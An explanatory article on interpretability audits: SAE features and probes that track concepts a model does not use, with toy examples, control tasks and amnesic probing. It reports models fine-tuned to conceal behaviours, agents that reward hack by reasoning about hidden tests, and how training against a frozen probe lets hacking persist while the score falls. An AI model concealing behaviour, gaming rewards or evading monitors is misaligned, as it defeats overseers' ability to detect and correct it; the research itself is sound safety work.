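# Interpretable features that a model does not use, and how they mislead internal audits

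## Dictionary features and what it means for a model to use one

An internal audit of a language model examines the numbers the model computes as well as the text it writes. It is used for alignment auditing, the term *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses for investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviour. An auditor can read a model's features. A feature is an entry in a learned dictionary, with a label such as "flattery" or "deception", that is active on some inputs and zero on others. A feature can match its label almost perfectly and still have no effect on what the model does. An auditor who names such a feature as the source of a behaviour is mistaken, and can't detect the mistake from the feature's activity alone.

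Fine-tuning is a common reason to examine a model's features. A developer takes a model trained on a large body of text and trains it further on a much smaller set to give it a skill, a tone or a persona. This can also give the model habits that the developer never intended. Sheshadri and colleagues used fine-tuning to instil habits deliberately, so that auditors would have models to practise on. They trained one of 14 behaviours into each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and then trained the copies not to confess. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. They used LoRA, which freezes an original weight matrix W and learns only a small correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. B and A are thin matrices that hold few numbers. Most of the computation in such a model therefore comes from the original, as do most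 of the concepts that its features track.

### From activations to a dictionary

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update (partly from the vectors at earlier tokens) and adds it on:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + updateₗ

This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix U, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The next token is chosen from those with high scores.

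The separate coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, worked instead from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a network fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions almost, though not quite, at right angles to one another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to find those directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from the list:

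fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector eᵢ is the direction along which the encoder reads feature i, dᵢ is the direction that the feature writes back, bᵢ and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term measures how poorly the SAE reconstructs the activation. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, so the SAE learns to represent each activation with few features. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE trades for using fewer features. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features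 were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with the rest not captured by any feature.

The SAE takes x as input and is trained to reconstruct it, and nothing in the training objective refers to the model's output. A direction that accounts for enough of the variation in x will therefore tend to get a dictionary entry, whether or not any later layer reads it.

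The penalty also distorts the strengths by pushing them all towards zero. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this distortion in a toy network by holding fixed which features were active and refitting only their strengths. Refitting raised the strengths by 22.5% in a dictionary trained with such a penalty, and changed them by 0.05% in a TopK dictionary, which has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

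### How a feature gets its name

After training, the entries are numbered but not named. To name one, a researcher runs a large collection of text through the model and sorts the passages by how strongly they activate the entry. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20. For one entry in their largest dictionary, the passages with the strongest activations nearly all refer to the Golden Gate Bridge, while those with weaker activations include references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

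Nobody can read the passages for millions of entries, so researchers have another language model write a short description of each and help check it against more text. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations for each of several features on a scale from 0, where the description has nothing to do with the passage, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the activating text. Strong activations scored well. The scale measures specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The researchers found it harder to measure how reliably the feature becomes active when the concept is present. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats every such description as a hypothesis and cites tests in which one description also fitted unrelated features.

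Another aid is the logit lens, which interprets a direction by the output tokens whose scores it would raise if it went straight to the final layer. For a feature, this means multiplying dᵢ by U and listing the tokens whose scores rise most. The list leaves out the layers in between, which can amplify, transform or cancel the direction, so it does not measure the feature's actual effect on the output. Any direction, even a random one, also produces a list of top tokens when multiplied by U.

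All of this yields a label without anyone changing a value inside a running model and observing the effect. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they discuss a feature for errors in code. The feature was active on misspelt variable names, division by zero and similar bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not on a typing error in English prose. They concluded that it responds to bugs, and added that showing an effect on behaviour would take different experiments. They were even more cautious about their features for lying and power-seeking, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

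Auditors usually see features that are already labeled. In the AuditBench trials, Sheshadri and colleagues took activations from 50 generic prompts at layer 50 of the suspect model, looked up the 50 strongest features at each token in a dictionary from the interpretability company Goodfire, and had a language model discard the tokens where the features shared no common theme. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search that started with concepts instead. Staff listed worrying concepts, such as deception and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored), found features that matched them, and flagged training transcripts on which a feature's peak activation fell in the 99th percentile of a reference set. An active feature does not by itself show that the model is doing what the label describes, so they then discarded the groups of transcripts in which the feature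 was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

Company practice has partly changed since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a white-box review with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a written explanation. The explanation is more detailed than a label, but it still describes what an activation contains and doesn't establish whether the model acts on that content.

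### Four claims about one feature

"The model has a deception feature" can mean several things, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) distinguishes association, control, sufficiency and use, and sets them out as tests.

A feature is associated with a concept when its values differ between inputs that contain the concept and inputs that do not. The naming procedure produces only evidence of association.

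Control means that editing the feature changes the behaviour. Researchers usually test for it by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations or fixing the feature at a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They regarded results like this as compelling evidence that their labels fit the way the model uses its features. Che and Li would accept them only as evidence of control. Setting a feature that high takes it far outside its natural range, the values it has on ordinary inputs, and may trigger computations that the feature never affects within that range.

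Sufficiency means that the feature's natural values reproduce the behaviour. To test this, a researcher takes an input on which the model shows the behaviour and a matched input on which it does not, copies the feature's value from the first run into the second, and measures how much of the difference in behaviour the copied value reproduces.

A model uses a feature if the model's own computation depends on it. One way to get evidence of use is to copy the feature's value from an input without the behaviour into the input that shows it, and see whether the behaviour fades. Another is to edit an earlier part of the model so that both the feature and the behaviour are disturbed, then restore only the feature and see whether the behaviour comes back. Che and Li accept either result as evidence of use but don't require either one.

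An idle feature tracks a concept, but the behaviour under study does not depend on it. A feature may be idle for one behaviour or set of inputs and not for another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about ablation, which removes a feature by setting it to zero or to its average. If the behaviour disappears, the feature was necessary under the tested conditions, but a different feature might have compensated on other inputs.

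### A model with two units

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how much the claims can differ. The variable t is 1 when a text is about medicine and 0 otherwise. The model has two internal units, h1 and h2, and both equal t. Its output y is 1 when it adds a warning to see a doctor.

Suppose the output is y = h1, and a feature that reads h2 identifies medical texts without error. Setting h2 to 0 on a medical text leaves y at 1, because y does not depend on h2. Setting h2 to 1 on a text about gardening likewise leaves y at 0. The feature passes association and fails the other three claims. Since h1 and h2 take identical values on every input, they have the same top-activating passages, earn the same description and get the same score from any classifier, so only an intervention can distinguish them, however much text is examined.

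Now suppose the output is y = max(h1, h2). On a medical text, removing h1 leaves max(0, 1) = 1, and removing h2 leaves max(1, 0) = 1, so an auditor who tests the units one at a time finds no effect. Removing both drops y to 0, so the model relies completely on the pair. The result also depends on how the auditor removes a unit. If half of all texts are medical, the average value of h1 is 0.5, and replacing h1 with this average raises y from 0 to 0.5 on the gardening text, whereas setting h1 to zero does not change y on any text.

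In the first of the two remaining wirings, h2 drives a second output z, which controls whether the reply is a list, but h2 does not affect the warning. In the second, the warning is y = h1 + ReLU(h2 − 1), so h2 contributes nothing at its natural values of 0 and 1 and affects the warning only when it exceeds 1.

| Wiring | Medical text, h2 set to 0 | Gardening text, h2 set to 1 | Gardening text, h2 set to 3 | Medical text, both set to 0 |
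|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = h1 | y stays 1 | y stays 0 | y stays 0 | y falls to 0 |
| y = h1, z = h2 | y stays 1, z falls to 0 | y stays 0, z rises to 1 | y stays 0, z rises to 3 | y and z fall to 0 |
| y = h1 + ReLU(h2 − 1) | y stays 1 | y stays 0 | y rises to 2 | y falls to 0 |
| y = max(h1, h2) | y stays 1 | y rises to 1 | y rises to 3 | y falls to 0 |

Removing h2 alone does not change the warning in any version of the model. Steering h2 up to 3 changes it in the last two rows, even though the model in the third row does not use h2 on any natural input. A steering effect therefore does not establish that a model uses a feature.

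### Three cases that look alike

When an auditor removes a feature and the audited behaviour continues, there are three possible explanations. The first is that the feature affects nothing, as in the top row of the table. The second is that it affects something other than the audited behaviour. For example, h2 determines the reply's list layout but does not affect the warning, so it would be false to say that h2 does nothing. An auditor who measures only the warning cannot distinguish these two cases, but does not need to if the audit is only about the warning.

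The remaining possibility is that a duplicate backs the feature up, as under y = max(h1, h2). The model does use this feature, but a test that only removes it will misclassify it as unused. As Lamsiyah and colleagues put it, redundant pathways can make a genuinely used feature dispensable under ablation. Che and Li's restoring test handles this case better. Erasing the flag from both units on a medical text removes the warning, and setting h2 back to 1 brings it back. Under y = h1, the same restoration of h2 has no effect. Duplicates can also arise outside toy models. SAEs can create them in the description even where the model has a single direction, because a dictionary often splits one concept across several features. Removing one of these features may underestimate how much the model relies on the concept.

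A feature can also look unused because of a fault in the dictionary that has little to do with the model. Bal trained SAEs on a toy network whose true concepts were known, and counted a concept as recovered when some dictionary entry had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the concept's direction. For 2 of 22 recovered concepts in a well-trained dictionary, and 17 of 22 in a degraded one, the matching entry was never active when the concept was present. Removing an entry that is already zero changes nothing, whether or not the model uses the concept.

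One cause is geometric. The network had stored some concepts in pairs, at opposite ends of a single line, and an encoder with a ReLU registers only one end. The dictionary entry therefore fits both concepts but responds to only one. In five such pairs, Bal found that removing the entry had exactly zero effect for the silent concept, while steering along it had strong and specific effects. The network was built to be easy, so these counts can't be used as estimates for a production model. They do show that a null result from removal is uninformative unless the feature was active to begin with.

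### Two ways for an audit to go wrong

The most direct error that idle features can cause is a false alarm. Suppose a feature labelled "concealment" is active while a fine-tuned model answers customers, and the auditor reports a hidden aim. If the computation that produces the answers does not use the feature, the report is wrong. The developer may then withhold a sound model, or try to fix it by suppressing the feature and find that its answers do not change. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning does not remove the risk. In the two-unit model, any training that made the medical flag more frequent or stronger would raise h1 and h2 together, so the unused unit would change as much as the one that drives the warning.

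The opposite error is false reassurance, where the auditor checks a feature that is easy to read and misses the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Suppose again that the output is y = h1, and that the dictionary has an entry for h2 but none for h1. The auditor removes the only medical feature in the dictionary, sees the warning continue, and reports that the warning does not depend on the topic, when in fact it depends only on the topic, through h1. The test correctly showed that the model does not use the h2 feature, but the auditor was wrong to draw a conclusion about the warning from that result alone.

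In real dictionaries, a mechanism may sit in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, where there is no feature to inspect. Templeton and colleagues' figures put this part at up to 35% of the variance. An inactive feature can also mislead an auditor. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a more general one on the inputs it covers. A general "flattery" feature might then stay at zero while the model flatters poets, because a narrower feature for praise of verse carries the information. An auditor who watches only the general feature would miss the flattery in those replies.

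## Probing studies of information a model encodes but does not need

Before feature dictionaries became common, researchers working with probes had already found that a model's activations can be associated with a property the model does not use. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one chosen property from a model's activations. Researchers choose that property before training the probe, whereas they label an SAE feature after training.

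To run a probing experiment, a researcher passes a set of texts through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and stores the activation x at a chosen layer and token. The researcher also gives each text a label ℓ, which is 1 if the text has the property (a verb in the past tense, say) and 0 if it does not. The classifier is usually linear:

p(x) = σ(w · x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the direction w and the constant b to minimise −ℓ log p(x) − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p(x)), averaged over the labelled texts. The researcher then tests the probe on texts not used in training and reports its accuracy or AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

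A high held-out score shows that this kind of classifier can recover the property, or something correlated with it, from that layer's activations on texts like those in the test set. In Che and Li's terms, this is only association. A probe on h2 in the two-unit model would get a perfect score even though h2 is idle.

A low probe score is also unreliable evidence that a model ignores a property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for image patches containing objects influenced the model's count, although a linear probe could decode the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, the probe decoded the count well from the same patches, but their activations no longer influenced the model's count.

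### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe has its own parameters, so its accuracy can partly reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the activations encode. If an activation identifies the word "dog", a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, for which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence of that word. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

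A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, called selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer thus added 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones. Shrinking it to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the most popular way of limiting such probes, did not help.

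Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may only make the identity of each word easier to read. They also probed an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. The probe reached 96.3% on this network, so a score in the high nineties does not show that the network above the word vectors has learned any grammar. Researchers later applied this kind of baseline to SAEs.

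*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that a baseline is needed but objects to using the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best way to solve the task is therefore simply to memorise each word's tag, and the task is not much like natural language.

One way to meet this objection is to design the control around the shortcut a particular probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states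 at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

Selectivity helps show whether a score comes from the probe itself or from information in the activations. It does not show whether the model uses the property. A probe on h2 has nothing to memorise, so it would pass any selectivity control even though the model does not use h2.

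### Training sets in which a property cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that second issue by changing what the model had to learn. Their task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense from a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs. Tense is constant in this subset, so it can't help a network choose between answers. They trained one set of networks on the subset and another on an equally large sample of the whole collection, then probed both for tense, using sentences in either tense. They repeated this for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. No word that marked the property appeared in both the probe's training and test data, so the probe couldn't succeed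 by memorising words.

The table gives probe accuracy for one of their architectures, a recurrent network that averages its internal states. Guessing scores 50%.

| Starting word vectors | Training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Property varies | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Pretrained | Property constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Random | Property varies | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
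| Random | Property constant | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

The probes were about as accurate whether or not the property could have helped the network with its task. An auditor who saw only the 82.8% might conclude that the network uses tense in its reasoning, even though its training did not reward doing so.

Ravichander and colleagues then built a controlled artificial task. Each input was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the correct answer depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The network solved the task perfectly, and a probe could still tell with 90.3% accuracy whether a string contained a c. They next tried to remove this information by training the network to defeat a second classifier that looked for the c. At every strength of this training, a new probe still detected the c with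 at least 94% accuracy.

These experiments show that the task does not need the property, which is slightly weaker than showing that the network does not use it. A network trained only on past-tense pairs might still react to the present tense in some arbitrary way. Ruling that out requires an intervention such as amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe finds and measures the effect on behaviour. The networks were also small and predate current language models, but the same gap between encoding and use appears in newer ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found directions in Qwen3 14B from which a linear readout often recovered a concept's parent category reasonably well, but which gave only weak control over the model's word predictions.

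### Why unused information persists

Much of the information that a model encodes but does not need comes from earlier training. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced pretrained word vectors with random ones, probe accuracy for tense fell by about 20 points, so the pretrained vectors had supplied most of the signal before training on the inference task began. LoRA fine-tuning retains even more from earlier training, because the original weights stay frozen.

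Models also encode information they do not need because it comes with information they do need. A network that compares sentences has to distinguish "walks" from "walked", and whatever distinguishes those words also encodes tense. A customer-service model that has to understand complaints about fraud will probably represent deception, whether or not it deceives anyone.

Training also does little to remove information a network does not need. Suppose a layer writes x = Mz, where z is its input and M its weights. The gradient of the loss L with respect to M is (∂L/∂x)zᵀ, and its component along a direction v is (v · ∂L/∂x)zᵀ. If no later computation depends on the component of x along v, changing that component does not change the loss, so v · ∂L/∂x = 0 and gradient descent leaves M unchanged along v. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would remove the information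 only slowly. Limited capacity can reduce how much of it a network keeps. In the artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues found that smaller networks retained less information about the irrelevant letter, although they solved the task as well as larger ones.

### Probes as monitors in 2025 and 2026

Ravichander and colleagues criticised the use of probes to explain how a model performs a task. Developers now often use probes to flag possible problems. A probe uses activations that the model has already computed, so it costs far less than checking every conversation with a second language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The findings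 informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies the method to a model's own misconduct. The company ran three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents, and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs, depending on model and benchmark. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution when the instructions were to solve the problem independently. To find an internal signal, the researchers used simple synthetic code examples and took a difference in means:

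d = mean(x on hacking examples) − mean(x on honest examples)

The projection d · x then measures how far a new activation lies in the hacking direction. To check what the direction represents, they looked for the internet text that activates it most strongly. One passage describes computer makers who optimise their machines for a speed test, and another describes an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither resembles the synthetic code, which is good evidence that the direction tracks a general concept of gaming a measure. But this is the same kind of evidence used to label SAE features, and it supports only an association between the direction and the concept, which is weaker than the word "know" in the title suggests.

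Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that monitors of the model's written reasoning miss. Because hacking is so common, a monitor's accuracy is less informative than the share of honest runs it flags. Where 96% of runs contain a hack, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time.

A probe is also less useful where the output already reveals the behaviour. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a model with half a billion parameters that learned to exploit a planted bug in an arithmetic grader. Probes detected the exploit almost perfectly, but so did simple checks on the text. This model learned only crude hacks, so the result is weak evidence about agents that hide what they are doing. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal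 Activations*, see the advantage of probes in detecting a hack while the model is still writing its response.

### Whether a detector must be part of the mechanism

Someone who runs such a monitor can fairly reply that it is not defective just because the model does not use the feature it reads. An alarm is useful if most of the runs it flags contain the behaviour and if it flags most of the runs that do. Both conditions depend on how often the alarm and the behaviour occur together, not on whether the feature causes the behaviour. With y = h1, for example, an alarm that reads h2 would sound on exactly the texts that receive a medical warning.

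Information that a model does not use can be more valuable than information it does. In separate work on hallucination, Goodfire cites research suggesting that models carry internal signals of their own errors but do not appear to use them properly. If a model acted fully on such a signal, it would make fewer of those errors, leaving less for a probe to catch.

The reply holds for alarms but not for explanations, as an experiment on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, illustrates. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with an established truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to the feature. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both flipped the answer on 13% of statements,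 and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out statements the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, so the features specific to the probe had some effect. Even so, an auditor who listed the probe's top features as the source of the model's answers would mostly have listed the wrong ones.

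The same limit applies to how a developer can respond to an alarm. Goodfire proposes pausing runs when a hack is under way and fixing the tasks that encourage hacking. Both responses work even if the detector's signal only correlates with the behaviour. Suppressing the detected direction inside the model would work only if that direction affected the behaviour.

### When the inputs change

An alarm on a feature the model doesn't use depends on a correlation that the model's computation does nothing to maintain. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested for such features in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. They could read from the activations how deeply a bracket was nested and how far it was from its partner, but ablating the corresponding directions had little effect on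 performance. The models instead used attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, to find the most recent unclosed bracket. On harder versions of the task, blocking that one attention link lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random link.

On longer and more deeply nested strings, the models stayed at least 99.4% accurate and the attention link remained a near-perfect readout. The probes for depth and distance still ranked cases roughly correctly, but their numerical predictions became worse than always guessing the average. In a companion task with English sentences, the model needs to know whether the subject is singular or plural to choose a verb. A probe for this information stayed at 99% or above on unfamiliar inputs, while a probe for the number of distracting phrases collapsed.

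This fits the worry about idle detectors only loosely. The models are tiny, and a count is harder to extrapolate than a choice between singular and plural. Sharma and colleagues also found that the depth and distance directions help compute where attention goes, so they are not wholly idle.

Probes can also generalise poorly in larger models, but these studies do not show whether this happens because the models don't use the probed features. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones, and that handling long prompts required new probe designs. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) tried to exclude features that correlate with deception or flattery only by accident. It first extracted a few directions that separate harmful from harmless personas, then trained probes on those directions alone. Across 10 datasets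 these probes generalised better than probes trained on raw activations.

### When the model trains further

Fine-tuning can also make a probe less accurate, because it changes the model's activations but not the probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data and refusal on two open models, froze the probes and then updated the models. After the three kinds of LoRA-based fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, and 13.75% fell below 0.70, where Duan counts a probe as unusable. Storing the weights at lower precision, which is meant to preserve behaviour, caused such losses in at most 3.3% of cases. Large losses were most common among privacy probes (57%) and least common among refusal probes (8%).

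Most of the information survived, since new probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. This suggests that its direction had moved. Features that the model uses can also move. Training adjusts the later layers to match the new direction, but it does not adjust a frozen probe. Duan did not test which of the monitored directions the models used, so the losses can't be attributed to the models not using those directions.

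An update can also leave AUROC unchanged while causing the kind of failure that matters most to an operator. If it raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of texts does not change, but more harmless texts cross a fixed alarm threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then applied ordinary public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine cases of the study's first phase.

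Some frozen monitors keep working as the model changes. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built a monitor on an early version of a coding model. It still detected reward hacking, without being updated, after reinforcement learning had made hacking more common. Qu could also suppress hacking by steering with the same representation. The monitor therefore reads a representation that gives control over the behaviour, so its continued success is little evidence of how well a monitor would work if it read a feature the model does not use.

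Idle features matter most when a developer uses the detector's score as a training signal. Suppose y = h1 is the unwanted behaviour and training penalises h2. The model can lower h2 to zero without changing y, so the detector's score falls while the behaviour continues. A penalty on h1 would reduce the behaviour as well, unless training found another way to produce it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall during fine-tuning while the behaviour persists, and tests refitting the probe after each update to the model. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk for monitors that read text, which may detect hacking early in training but miss it later. In its hallucination work, Goodfire also used probe scores as rewards, but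 it ran the probes on a frozen copy of the model so that training could not alter the activations they read.

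## Amnesic probing and other removal experiments

To learn whether a model uses what a probe finds, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the output. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed finding a property with a probe, deleting it from the activations, and measuring how much worse the model gets at its task. A large drop in performance suggests that the model relied on the property, while little or no drop suggests that it did not.

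The amnesic probing experiments used BERT, an early language model from Google that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it. BERT has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers.

### Deleting a property by repeated projection

The deletion method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations. The probe learns a direction w.
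2. Remove from every activation its component along w. What remains lies in the probe's null space, the set of vectors x for which w · x = 0.

The projection is

P = I − wwᵀ / ‖w‖², so that Px = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

Elazar and colleagues trained each subsequent probe on the projected activations and stopped once a new probe scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the projected activations through the rest of the model and measured how accurately it predicted words.

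For example, suppose an activation is x = (2, 1, 5) and the probe learns w = (3, 4, 0). Then w · x = 10 and ‖w‖² = 25, so the projection subtracts 0.4w = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5). The probe's output is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, as it is for every other projected activation. But the third coordinate has not changed, and it may also separate the groups. If the next probe learns w = (0, 0, 1), the second round leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0). Two rounds have then removed two of the three dimensions. A property with many labels loses dimensions faster, because each round removes a direction for every label.

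### The two controls

Deleting this many directions may harm the model, whatever they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore also deleted the same number of directions chosen at random. They counted a property as used only if deleting it did more harm than the random deletion.

Their other control tests whether the drop in accuracy comes from losing the property or something else removed along with it. They attached a vector of 32 numbers representing the correct label to each projected activation, then retrained the layers that follow the deletion. If accuracy returns, the missing label is enough to account for the drop. This doesn't rule out other losses, since the retrained layers may use the label to compensate for them.

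### Results for six properties

In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. The researchers deleted each property from the output of the last layer, just before the step that scores the vocabulary. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical role, and entity labels mark names of people, places and so on. The last four columns are percentages.

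| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion | With label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Entity label | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
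| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels, parts of speech and entity labels matter for word prediction. The evidence is weakest for dependency labels. Deleting them removed 738 of the 768 directions, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.8%, so the projection must have removed other information too.

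The model appears not to use phrase boundaries to predict words. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet deleting this information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss from deletion had a magnitude of about 0.09 (p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Still, the probe was least accurate for dependency labels, whose deletion harmed word prediction most, so an auditor who ranked properties by probe accuracy would have put these labels last.

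The average loss also hides large differences between types of word. In a harder version of the task, BERT had to predict a hidden word and got 57% right before any deletion. Deleting part-of-speech information (12 tags) cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the". Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%, so a test on nouns alone would have missed most of the effect. The deletion also led BERT to predict content words in place of small grammatical words, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

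The harder task also changed the result for dependency labels. Accuracy fell to 4.67% whether the labels or random directions were deleted, which under the researchers' own rule is no evidence that the model uses the labels. Phrase ends mattered most at layer 6. A null result at the last layer therefore shows only that the model does not use a property at that point, and an earlier layer may have used it.

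### Deleting correlated information by mistake

INLP deletes whatever its probes detect, which can include more than the property it is meant to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can give weight to a correlated feature even when the concept's own feature would give perfect accuracy. The proof covers probes that separate two groups by the widest possible margin. A correlated feature can widen the margin for the hardest cases, so training can give it weight.

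Removing a probe's direction can change a model's answers even when the model ignores the probed concept. In a two-dimensional example, an activation is (m, c), where c encodes the concept, and the model answers "yes" whenever m is positive, regardless of c. Because m and c correlate in the probe's training data, the probe learns w = (1, 2) instead of (0, 1). Projecting out w turns (1, 3) into (−0.4, 0.2) and (1, −3) into (2, −1). The model answered "yes" to both inputs before the edit, but now answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second because they differ in c.

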